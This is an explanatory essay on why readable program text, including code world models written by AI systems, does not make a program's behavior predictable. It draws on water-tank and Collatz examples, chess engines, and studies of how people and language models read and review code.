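# Readable program text versus predictable program behavior

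## Source text, behavior and symbolic world models

A computer program's source text is the program as written, usually in a language such as Python that a trained person can read. Its behavior is what it does when run, across all the inputs it may receive and circumstances in which it may run. A person can read a few lines of source text in seconds, but those lines can produce more runs than anyone could list, because each new input may cause the program to execute different steps. Someone can therefore understand every line of a program and still be unable to predict what it will do.

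Programmers have always had to deal with the gap between reading a program and predicting its behavior. This gap now also matters for AI safety, because several research groups have built AI systems that model their surroundings by writing a program. People can read that program in a way they can't read the billions of numbers inside a neural network. Auditors have the most reason to read it, because they must judge from the text and from tests whether a system is acceptable.

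### A tank, a pump and a drain

Consider a water tank that starts at 0 litres and must never hold more than 90. Time moves in steps. At each step a controller turns the pump on or off, and a short Python function computes the level at the end of the step from the level at its start:

```python
def next_level(level, pump_on):
    change = 0
    if pump_on:
        change = change + 7
    if level > 80:
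        change = change - 10
    return level + change
```

If the pump is on, the level rises by 7. If the level was above 80 at the start of the step, a drain also removes 10. The drain responds to the level before the pump ran, so it always acts one step late.

The function has two inputs, the level and the pump setting. The level is also the tank's state, the information the program needs from one step to work out the next. A run is the series of levels that a series of pump settings produces, and the tank's behavior includes all such runs. With two possible settings at each step, there are 4,096 possible series of settings over twelve steps and more than a billion over thirty. The limit of 90 does not appear in the function. It is a requirement that someone sets for the tank, and whether the tank meets it depends on its behavior.

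### What a world model is for

The tank function is a tiny world model. A world model predicts how part of the world will change, given its present state and an action. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before it acted. In the late 1960s, the AI system SHRDLU answered questions about toy blocks using a hand-built model of a table top. Such models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Neural networks revived the idea because they can learn a model from data, without a programmer building it by hand.

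The core of a world model is a transition function, T: S × A → S, which takes a state from the set S and an action from the set A and returns the next state. For the tank, S is the set of possible levels, A contains "on" and "off", and T(70, on) = 77. *Agent2World* (2025) defines a symbolic world model as an executable program that combines such a function with a set of actions and a set of predicates, which are named statements that are true or false in a given state. When the outcome depends on chance, the function returns a probability for each possible next state, as in *One Life to Learn* (2025), whose system infers the laws of a simulated world from a single episode of exploration.

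A planner is the part of an agent that uses a world model and a goal to choose actions. Suppose the goal is to have as much water in the tank as possible after three steps. Starting from an empty tank, the planner lists the eight possible sequences of pump settings and applies the function three times for each, which gives final levels of 0, 7, 14 or 21 litres. It picks the sequence that keeps the pump on for all three steps, carries out only the first action, observes the real level and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control.

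A similar experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) shows how much a planner's score depends on its model. The planner looked three steps ahead through a program that the system had written and checked, and scored 7.5 over a twelve-step episode, the same as when it planned with the true environment. A rule of thumb with no model scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted the next states instead, the compute it required limited the planner to two steps of lookahead, and the score fell to 0. Formatting may explain part of that failure, because the software treated any reply it could not parse as "nothing changes". The experiment also covered only one small environment. Still, a planner acts on its model's predictions, so errors in them can lead it to take the wrong actions.

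### Weights, code, rules and graphs

A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts these weights until the network's predictions fit the data. A network trained on a long record of the tank might predict the next level almost perfectly, but its file would contain only weights, so an auditor could not find a line specifying when the drain opens.

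A system can make good predictions without a coherent model of what it predicts. Researchers at Harvard and MIT studied a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, as Quanta Magazine recounts. Its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets, revealing that it had learned a patchwork of local rules of thumb rather than a consistent street map.

A symbolic world model stores the same kind of knowledge in the form of a program, a set of rules or a graph of named variables. The Python function above models the tank as a program. A rule set would state each condition separately, in logic. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026), for example, a state is a list of named concepts, each true or false. One transition rule, paraphrased, is that if the agent is in cell (1,2), the action is "right" and there is no wall in cell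 (1,3), the agent will next be in cell (1,3). A graph of the tank would have four nodes, for the pump, the present level, the drain and the next level. One arrow would run from the present level to the drain, and the pump, the present level and the drain would each have an arrow to the next level.

Bai (2026) argues in *VisualPatchWorld* that the practical difference is in repair, because a neural predictor that gets the future wrong has no equation or line of code that a person could find and correct. Bai's own system writes the dynamics of simulated robot tasks as Python, and its results suggest that readable models can perform worse on some tasks. It succeeded in 86% of attempts to handle a cube but only 22% of attempts to push a block, where contact between objects is hard to describe. A neural model that works from images, which Bai reran for reference, succeeded in 74% of cube attempts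 and 96% of block attempts. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff in general terms. Weights can capture an environment faithfully but are hard to verify, while code can be verified but covers one environment at a time.

### Where the hope of inspection comes from

Much of the interest in readable world models comes from a worry about unreadable ones. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would work like the human brain, has described this worry in detail. He argues that more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, "learns from scratch", meaning that its signals are at first useless for behavior and a learning algorithm gradually makes them useful. A brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of abilities of a capable person) would acquire its world model the same way, as one or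 more huge data structures that fill up during training. The entries would have no labels, because no person put them there.

Byrnes has illustrated the result with an imaginary graph of ten million nodes and a billion connections. In one entry, node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with strength 0.16209. This might mean that a certain brand of tire often comes with a certain style of hubcap. Each connection is simple by itself, but because the nodes have no names, a reader of the file couldn't tell what it represents.

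This matters to Byrnes because the things people would want an AGI to pursue, such as acting honestly or curing a disease, are abstract concepts. These concepts would be somewhere in that structure, if the system had formed them at all, and a programmer cannot connect a goal to a concept he cannot find. Even patient study of the entries might not be enough, because there would be millions of them, some might be impossible to describe, and the system would keep changing them as it learned.

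A symbolic world model seems to remove the obstacle, since its entries have names and its rules can be read. Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) perhaps states this hope most plainly. Ruthenis wants a process that produces a very powerful world model in a symbolic language, so that interpreting it would be like understanding "a vast complex codebase" while learning new physics from a textbook.

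The argument that this is possible rests on compression. The shortest full description of a large body of data would state each regularity once and define later terms using earlier ones. If one measures length in Python, the description has to start from terms that people already know. Including a neural network would make it much longer, because every weight would add to the length. A reader could then pick any definition, trace its terms back to ordinary Python, and work forward again in steps small enough to grasp. The argument assumes that the world itself breaks up into such steps. As evidence, Ruthenis cites the human mind, which copes with cells, companies and software by dividing them into parts. The process is still a plan. Ruthenis regards the theory of one of its three subproblems as well developed and has only preliminary ideas for another.

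Byrnes grants that a probabilistic model with distinct parts would be easier to read than a deep network, but he expects one that covers everything an AGI knows to need at least millions of nodes and to be unreadable by default. However, game engines and epidemic simulators are also large symbolic models, and teams maintain them even though no single member understands the whole. But people wrote those models and chose the names in them as they went.

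### World models that exist as code

At a smaller scale, AI systems already write world models that a person can read. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model turn the rules of ten games into Python, and a search program that planned with the result matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of them. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, built an agent that writes a Python model of an unfamiliar game while playing it, and that completed all 183 levels of the public games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose games come without rules or a stated goal. Wu (2026), in *Kepler*, describes an agent that keeps its theory of each game in a single file, `world_model.py`, and that reached the maximum score on the same 25 games. (A language model from Meta named CWM, short for "Code World Model", is a different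 kind of thing: Meta trained it on records of programs running, and what it learned is in its weights.)

These systems build their models by trial and correction. Lehrach and colleagues' system plays a few games at random and turns every recorded move into an automatic test of whether the program, given the same state and action, returns the state that followed. Failures go back to the language model, which revises the program until it passes every test or the budget runs out. As Wu's agent plays, the software also tries to predict the next screen from the agent's file before an action, and cancels the rest of the plan if the prediction is wrong. If the file yields no prediction, the action still goes ahead but is labeled "unverified".

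Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, points out that a perfect match with past observations does not show that a model is accurate in situations the agent has not yet met. If the tank's pump is always on, for example, a model without the drain rule would reproduce the first twelve steps of the run without error, because the drain does not open during those steps.

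Rodionov also found that capable agents do not always need a program of this kind. With the language model GPT-5.5, agents that kept their theory of the game in prose scored higher than agents that also had to maintain it as code, but agents under a stricter version of the code requirement, with fixed interfaces and replay tests, scored highest. An auditor who wants a readable program may therefore have to require agents to write one.

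Symbolic world models still cover only small worlds. According to *PoE-World* (2025), earlier systems that searched for one large program struggled beyond simple grids. *PoE-World* combines many small programs instead, which lets it model Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge. These models cover far less than the model of everything that Byrnes has in mind, but we can still use the tank example to examine how useful it is to read such a model.

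### Can the level pass 90?

If the pump stays on, the level rises by 7 litres at every step and reaches 77 at step 11. Step 12 starts at 77, which is not above 80, so the drain stays shut and the level reaches 84. That is 6 litres below the 90-litre limit, and the pump adds 7 at a time. The drain will open in the next step, which should help. But the planner may switch the pump on and off in whatever order suits its goal, which the function doesn't describe, and another order might bring the water to the drain's threshold at a worse moment. This run therefore doesn't show whether the tank can ever hold more than 90 litres.

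An auditor who has read the seven lines knows exactly how any single step works. A short proof can settle the question about 90, but the auditor may understand the whole text without having found that proof.

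## What "readable" and "predictable" mean, and why neither implies the other

Words such as "readable", "transparent" and "interpretable" blur the difference between understanding a program's lines and knowing what it will do. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine learning papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and gave reasons for valuing interpretability that sometimes conflicted.

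### Three senses of readable

In the weakest sense, a program is readable if a competent person can understand each line or rule on its own. Lipton calls this decomposability, and it requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A clear formula over anonymous variables is not decomposable. Even a part that seems clear can mislead. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Lipton points out that the weight on "vaccinated" may change sign depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency, so it can be wrong to read that weight as the effect of a vaccine on flu risk.

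A stricter sense concerns the whole program. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and, in "reasonable" time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that even a generous reading of the word excludes huge models. He concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who want simulatable models therefore keep them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its decision trees.

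Lipton also notes that a large model can take little work to use. A decision tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, but each prediction takes only twenty answers. A person could work out a case in a few minutes without looking at most of the tree.

In the strongest sense of "readable", the reader can explain why the program works. A person can step through a program without being able to do this, just as many people can do long division correctly without being able to explain why it gives the right answer. (Lipton's own third notion, algorithmic transparency, instead concerns the procedure that trains a model, such as whether one can prove that training will settle on a single solution.) The auditor of the tank cannot yet say what keeps the water below the limit, or whether anything does.

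### Four things to predict

Whether a program is predictable depends on what someone wants to predict. The easiest thing to predict is usually the output of one run, such as the 84 litres in the tank after twelve steps with the pump on. Whether any order of pump settings can take the water past 90 litres depends on all possible runs, and no single calculation answers it.

People who maintain programs also want to predict the effect of a small change. Suppose an engineer raises the drain's threshold from 80 to 84. With the pump always on, the first twelve steps are unchanged. The level is then 84, which is not above the new threshold, so the drain stays shut during step 13 and the level reaches 91.

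*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a test in which people answered two kinds of questions about a formula. Some were multiple-choice questions about its output, and others were about how it behaves when one variable moves across an interval. Working out a single case was not enough to answer the second kind, because a correct answer covers every value in the interval.

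Finally, one may want to predict how a program will behave over time in an environment where its outputs affect what happens next. Lipton describes a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. The data supported this because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less care, and the estimate would have become false. A reader could understand the whole model and still miss this, because it depends on how doctors use the output.

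Readability may even make a program's long-run behavior harder to predict. The credit-scoring company FICO chose a simple type of model partly because people could interpret it. Applicants can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, though this doesn't make them any more able to repay. Lipton warns that the score may lose its predictive power if enough applicants do this.

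The environment can make a program's behavior unpredictable even when the environment's rules are known. The research group AI Impacts calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After twelve bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Even a perfectly readable simulator of the table could not predict where the ball would be by then, because nobody can measure its starting position precisely enough.

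### The Collatz rule

Pinball is unpredictable because of measurement error. The next program takes a whole number as its input, so there is nothing to mismeasure:

```python
def steps_to_one(n):
    steps = 0
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
        steps = steps + 1
    return steps
```

The function repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it takes ten steps: 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and reaches a maximum of 9,232. A reader who understands all nine lines would have no reason to expect such a difference between consecutive numbers.

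Lothar Collatz introduced the problem in 1937. His conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. If it is false, some starting number either enters a different loop or grows without limit, and the function never returns for that number. Computers have checked every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹ and found no exception.

The Collatz conjecture remained open after the wave of AI proofs in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that dozens of open problems were solved within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. On December 1, theHigherGeometer (2026) still suggested on the mathematics server Mathstodon that Collatz was perhaps the hardest open conjecture among those simplest to explain.

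Binary notation makes part of the difficulty visible. In *Up or down at every integer*, Vasilyev (2026) counts "triple, add 1 and halve" as a single step, since tripling an odd number and adding 1 always gives an even one. Each step moves the number up or down by about half its value. The last k binary digits of the starting number determine the directions of the first k steps, and all patterns of k directions are equally common. For a number picked at random, the directions therefore behave like fair coin tosses for as many steps as the number has binary digits.

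This suggests that a typical sequence shrinks in the long run. A step up multiplies the number by about 3/2 and a step down halves it, so a sequence shrinks if fewer than about 63% of its steps go up, and coin tosses would give 50%. Riho Terras used this kind of reasoning in the 1970s to prove that almost every start eventually leads to a number smaller than itself. His result allows exceptions, and some numbers climb for a long time. The number 31, which is 11111 in binary, rises five times in a row before it first falls.

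A more recent partial result by Lech Mazur, with a computer-checked proof, is on ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics. It shows that at least some fixed positive fraction of the numbers below any sufficiently large limit reach 1 within 10.46 ln(*n*) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. For both 26 and 27 that bound is 34 steps, but 26 takes 10 steps and 27 takes 111. Even a strong theorem about many starting numbers may therefore leave open what happens from a particular one.

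### An uglier rule with a known fate

Vasilyev also asked how much the Collatz rule must change before anyone can prove what it does. In one version, odd numbers that leave a remainder of 9 or 15 when divided by 16 go down, to (*n* + 1)/2, instead of up. The change affects an eighth of all whole numbers, and Vasilyev proves that every starting number then reaches 1. Starting from 27, the sequence takes eight steps (41, 21, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1), compared with 70 under the original rule, counted the same way.

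The proof assigns a weight to each of the sixteen possible remainders and tracks the number multiplied by its weight. The weight is 38 for 27, 16 for 41 and 25 for 21. Although the sequence rises from 27 to 41, the weighted value drops from 1,026 to 656, and then to 525. Vasilyev shows that the weighted value falls at every step from any number of 76 or more. Every sequence therefore eventually stays below 414, and a computer checked each starting number up to that bound.

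Other versions change fewer numbers but need longer lists of exceptions. One has 22 exceptional remainders on division by 512, and another has 44 on division by 1,024. Both are harder to read than the original rule, and the reason each remainder is on the list is hard to guess. Yet mathematicians can predict where every sequence ends in these versions, which they cannot do for Collatz's two short cases.

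A much thinner set of exceptions produces the opposite behavior. Vasilyev makes certain even numbers go up instead of down, beginning with 2, 8, 12, 18 and 62. The list is infinite, but only 18 of these numbers are below a million. The sequence from 1 then increases forever. If the Collatz conjecture is true, every other start eventually joins that sequence and also grows without limit. Someone comparing the two rules would have trouble seeing that such rare exceptions could have this effect.

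### Unreadable code that always sorts

A program can be much harder to read than Vasilyev's rules and still be predictable in an important respect. One example is a sorting network, a fixed list of pairs of positions. For each pair, the program compares the numbers in those two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Sorting four numbers takes only the pairs (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4) and (2,3). A reader can explain why this works. The first four comparisons bring the smallest number to the front and the largest to the back, and the last one orders the middle two.

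A sorting network for sixteen numbers compares dozens of pairs of positions. If a computer search chose the pairs, they may follow no pattern that a person can describe. But by a theorem called the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every other list of the same length. A computer can quickly try all 65,536 lists of sixteen 0s and 1s. If the network sorts them all, anyone can predict that it will put any sixteen numbers in order.

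Each line of this program is still clear. A tool could change that by replacing the comparisons with equivalent arithmetic on bits, giving the variables meaningless names and compressing the result into a file that unpacks itself when it runs. If every rewriting step preserves the output, the guarantee still holds, even though nobody can follow the new text. But the guarantee covers only the output, so the proof of sorting doesn't show whether the file also sends a copy of the list to another computer.

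### The chess engine

Someone who reads a chess engine's source text cannot reliably predict its moves if they play worse than it does. If a reader could tell which move Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would choose in any position, they could play that move in their own games and would therefore play as well as Deep Blue.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, concludes that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves in order to build a superhuman chess player. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who was once told by an editor that no one could write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence.

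People can still predict some of the engine's moves. A club player will often foresee an obvious recapture, and anyone can predict a move when only one is legal. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also limits the claim to people working without a machine. The program text and the position may completely determine the move, but a person would need far too long to work it out by hand, so the engine is not simulatable in Lipton's sense.

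The same reader can still be confident of losing. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a local friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict the friend's next turn but can predict that they will arrive at the airport.

Someone can predict how a game will end better than the moves that lead there. Arbital explains this with an imaginary second player, RandomBlue. Before each turn, the reader gives every legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice. If there are twenty legal moves and the reader has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, each might get 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn, the reader's forecast is the same for both players, yet the reader should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

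When Deep Blue makes a move that the reader thought unlikely, the move is probably better than the reader realized and worsens the reader's prospects, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one drawn by lottery. The reader expects to lose to Deep Blue because it selects moves for their tendency to win, which the move-by-move forecasts leave out.

When a program is more capable than its reader, the predictions the reader can still make are mostly about results. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations and ranked the positions it found, so they had good reason to believe its moves would lead toward wins. A reader who does not know a system's goal may be able to infer it from the results of earlier actions and expect similar results later. A reader can also recognize some of the means a system uses without knowing its goal. In Arbital's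 example, an engineer could recognize that an alien machine's cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the power is for. The reader of a chess program can also hope to establish simple limits that hold in every game, such as that the program makes only legal moves.

These predictions require the reader to be right about the goal, or at least about how well the system pursues it. A passenger who is wrong about where the driver is going will also be wrong about where they will arrive. In very simple, closed settings, the reader may already know the best play, as many people do in noughts and crosses, so no player can be unpredictable by being better than the reader.

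### Why not just run it?

If you can run a program, you usually don't need to predict the output of a single run. There is no reason to work through the 111 steps from 27 by hand. Even a weak chess player can learn an engine's reply to a position by setting up the same position on another copy of the engine, although the copy is then doing the work that the player could not.

Running a program does much less to settle a question about all runs. The Collatz rule has passed more than 10²¹ tests, and the conjecture is still open. Other conjectures have passed many tests before failing. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, among the whole numbers up to any limit above 1, at least half have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is true for every limit below 906,150,257 but false at that number. Tests can also be inconclusive when a program might run forever. Someone who stops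 the Collatz function after a trillion steps cannot tell whether it was about to finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether every program will finish.

Whether a test detects a small change also depends on the inputs. Starting from 26, Vasilyev's first modified rule gives the same sequence as the original, because no number in the sequence leaves a remainder of 9 or 15. The sequences starting from 27 first differ at the second step. A trial run shows long-run behavior only if it includes the environment's response. The pneumonia model could have passed every test on past patients' records, because those patients' treatment had not depended on the model's output.

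A finite number of tests can sometimes settle a question about every run. Testing the sorting network on 65,536 lists does this, but only because the zero-one principle connects those lists to all the others. Without such an argument, even exhaustive testing covers only the runs that someone tried. For example, a computer could run the tank through all 4,096 series of twelve pump settings. If the drain's threshold were 84 instead of 80, the tank would pass every one of those tests, but a thirteenth step with the pump on could take the water to 91 litres.

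## How well people and language models predict code they can read

A simulated tank whose drain opens only above 84 litres passes every twelve-step test, but a careful reader could find the problem in the code without running it. To measure how often people notice such problems, researchers give programmers a piece of code, ask what it does or what is wrong with it, and check the answers. In recent years they have put similar questions to language models.

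### Clear code and understood code

Programmers are often advised to make code readable with descriptive names, short lines and shallow nesting. Researchers have turned some of this advice into formulas that score a snippet automatically. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested whether such scores also measure understanding. They showed 63 developers up to eight Java methods each and collected 444 evaluations. Participants first said whether they understood the method. Those who said yes answered three questions about it, and the researchers recorded how long they had spent.

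The researchers then compared the results with 121 metrics. Of these, 105 described the code, including its length, complexity and score on published readability formulas. Eleven described the documentation, and 5 described the developer's background. None correlated significantly with understanding, whether the measure was what developers believed they understood or how well they answered questions about the code.

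Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of code that is readable but hard to predict. Four lines of Java create a web client, fetch the cookies for an address, log them and add them to the client's header. The names are clear and the code is short, so every published formula would rate it as readable. But a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether `getCookie(url)` might return nothing, stop with an error or change something elsewhere, because the name describes only what the function is for and the rest of its behavior depends on code in another file.

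Asher Trockman and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier, smaller version of the data, from 46 developers. According to Scalabrino and colleagues, this reanalysis showed that a combination of metrics can separate understandable snippets from the others with some success. Scalabrino and colleagues then tried combinations on the full data and found that they did better than any single metric but were still too inaccurate to be useful in practice. The two results are broadly compatible, because the text of a snippet carries some information about how hard people will find it to understand, but not much.

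Part of the reason may be that people differ more than snippets do. In a small study from 2023, three master's students with similar experience fixed bugs in Java methods, and models based on code metrics predicted their times with a typical error of about 30%. Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues repeated the study with seven bachelor's students whose skills varied more (*A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*). They used the same 28 methods and found no correlation between the metrics and the students' times. In eight cases, only one of the students who attempted a method fixed it. Where several succeeded, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest. Seven students are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the larger study also included people with very different levels of experience.

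De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, avoided some of this variation by training models to predict which of two snippets people would find easier, instead of how easy one snippet is. Models that rated single snippets beat simple guessing by at most 33.4% on average, and often did worse than guessing. Models that compared two snippets improved on guessing by an average of up to 137.8%. However, about 12,100 of the 12,500 human judgments behind these results were students' ratings of how readable a snippet looked, and the rest came from the experiment that tested understanding. A team might use such a tool to decide which of two versions to keep, but it could not show whether an auditor had understood either one.

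### Four lines of C

The most direct way to test whether people can predict a program is to ask them what it will print. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, did this with very small C programs. They looked for confusing patterns in the winning entries of a contest for obfuscated code, and picked 19 that two researchers agreed were confusing. For each pattern they wrote several pairs of snippets. Both snippets in a pair do the same thing, but only one contains the pattern. The snippets averaged four lines, and each of 73 participants worked out the output of 84 by hand.

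Gopstein and colleagues found that 15 of the 19 patterns led to significantly more wrong answers, and they call these "atoms of confusion". The worst was a leading zero, which marks a number as base eight in C, so `013` means eleven. The share of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower for a snippet that prints `013` than for one that prints `11`. The weakest confirmed atom, a condition with no explicit comparison, such as `if (4 % 2)`, lowered the share by 10 points. The other four patterns made no significant difference, although two experts had expected them to.

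Another atom involves macros, abbreviations that C replaces with their text before it does any arithmetic. Suppose a program defines `M1` as `64 - 1` and then computes `M1 * 2`. A reader who thinks of `M1` as the number 63 will expect 126. But C computes `64 - 1 * 2`, and multiplication comes first, so the result is 62.

Layout can mislead in the same way. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) describes a snippet whose indentation leads readers to expect 7 when the answer is 3. This fragment has the same structure:

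```c
int a = 0, b = 1, r = 3;
if (a > 0)
    if (b > 0)
        r = 5;
else
    r = 7;
```

C ignores indentation and attaches `else` to the nearest `if`, the one about `b`. Since `a` is not above 0, the program never reaches that `if`, and `r` stays at 3. The indentation makes `else` look like it belongs to the first `if`, in which case `r` would become 7.

Readers who make this mistake may find every line readable and feel that they have understood it, and nothing in the code reveals the mistake. For this reason, *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021), which adapted the experiment to another language, also asked participants how certain they were of each answer.

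*Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) reports that the 15 atoms appear about once every 23 lines in 14 large C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel. They are also associated with bug fixes, but they may not cause the bugs, since difficult parts of a program may contain more of both. Programmers tend to add comments to atoms, so they seem to know about at least some of them. Still, *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites a survey in which programmers were often reluctant to rewrite confusing code that already worked.

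Gopstein and colleagues also tested four longer programs, taken from the same contest, on 43 people. They replaced all the names with labels such as `V1` and `F1`, then made a second version of each program without the atoms. People who read the second version were five times as likely to get the whole output right, and they gave up a quarter as often. The contest entrants wanted to confuse people, so the effect is probably smaller in normal code. People still made mistakes on the second version. Many did not know, for example, that C sets certain variables to 0 when the programmer gives them no value.

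Whether people predict a program's output correctly is also an imperfect measure of whether they understand its code. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) asked 14 programmers to explain their reasoning as they worked through eight snippets each. Five were students and the rest were professionals, including five who had written a popular C++ library. Some participants predicted the right output despite misunderstanding the code, while others understood the confusing part but made an unrelated mistake.

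A reader can misunderstand the tank's drain rule and still predict the first eleven levels correctly. Suppose they believe the drain responds to the level after the pump has run, when it responds to the level before. With the pump always on, their first wrong prediction comes at step 12, when they expect the drain to open and the level to fall to 74, but it rises to 84.

### Looking for a flaw without being told where

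Someone predicting a program's output is given an input, but a reviewer looking for flaws must also think of the input that causes trouble. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Edmundson and colleagues as evidence that people often fail at this. Edmundson's team hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

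Braz and colleagues wanted to know why developers miss flaws that are easy to understand. They asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of new Java code for managing employees' vacations. The researchers did not mention security. Each participant received one of two versions, both of which accepted user input without checking it.

One version pasted an employee number straight into a database query. An attacker could type a piece of query language in place of the number and so change the query. This is called SQL injection, and it is one of the best-known attacks on websites. In the other version, employees could buy extra vacation days, and the program calculated the cost by multiplying the number of days by a price. The program accepted negative numbers, so an employee could enter one and the company would pay the employee.

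After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it in the first review | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Negative number of days | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

Braz and colleagues also planted an ordinary bug to check the reviewers' effort, and 76 of the 146 found it. Finding the bug had no significant relationship with finding the vulnerability, so carelessness alone does not explain why reviewers missed the vulnerability.

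The readability of the code does not easily explain the difference between the two flaws. Any of these developers could have worked out from the code what the cost calculation gives for minus five days, but most apparently never thought to ask whether the cost could be negative. People who spotted the SQL injection often said they recognized it as a common problem, whereas the negative number has no famous example to remind a reviewer of it.

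Knowing what sort of problem to look for also helps. In a later experiment with 150 participants, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked only some reviewers to focus on security. Those reviewers were eight times as likely to find the vulnerabilities, which involved weak encryption and an error message that revealed sensitive information. Giving some of them a security checklist as well brought no significant further improvement, even when the checklist was tailored to the flaws in that code.

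In the first experiment, a warning helped only 7 of the 52 people who had missed the negative number. That doesn't necessarily conflict with this result, because the two experiments used different flaws, and the earlier warning came after people had already read the code once and formed a view of it. An auditor would probably do better to write down the questions before reading, because general alertness helps with familiar kinds of flaws, but alert readers can still miss a flaw that nobody has named.

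### When reading beats testing

Some evidence, however, favors reading. In the early 1980s, Basili and Selby compared reading with two kinds of testing (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, 1985). Their participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation. The four programs they used contained 34 faults in total, most of them made by accident by the original programmers. Each participant used all three methods, each on a different program.

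In functional testing, people chose test inputs based on the program's specification, without seeing the source text. In structural testing, they read the source text and chose inputs that together would run every statement at least once. In code reading, they could not run the program. They used stepwise abstraction, which means working out what each small part of a program does, combining these descriptions into larger ones, and comparing the result with the specification.

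The tank function illustrates this. The first three lines of its body set `change` to 7 if the pump is on and to 0 if it is off. The next two subtract 10 if the level at the start was above 80. The whole function, including its last line, therefore sets the new level to the old one, plus 7 if the pump is on, minus 10 if the old level was above 80. If the specification had said that the drain responds to the level after pumping, a reader would see the mismatch at this point.

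On average, the professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading than by functional or structural testing, or an extra 16 percentage points of the faults present. They also found more faults per hour by reading, although most of their previous experience was with functional testing and the programs had no comments. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and both did better than structural testing, while in the other group there was no significant difference between the three.

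Readers found more faults in how parts of a program connect, such as one part passing the wrong value to another, while functional testers found more faults that sent a program down the wrong path. Readers also had a better sense of how much they had missed. Basili (1997) later recalled in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* that readers thought they had found about half the faults and were right, while functional testers thought they had found nearly all of them and were wrong. More than 90% of the participants nevertheless believed functional testing had worked best.

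In an experiment by Runeson and Andrews, people who tested a program with access to its source text detected significantly more defects than people who inspected the text. But the inspectors traced a larger share of the defects they detected to the underlying cause, and the two groups found different defects. Basili notes that experiments in the 1970s had found little difference between reading and testing. He suspects this was because their participants read without any particular technique.

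Motivation also affects how well people read code. After the experiment, a NASA software laboratory made code reading part of its normal process, but to Basili's surprise, this barely reduced the number of defects. He suspected that developers were reading carelessly because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. A further experiment supported this explanation, since developers who knew they could not test their code read it more effectively.

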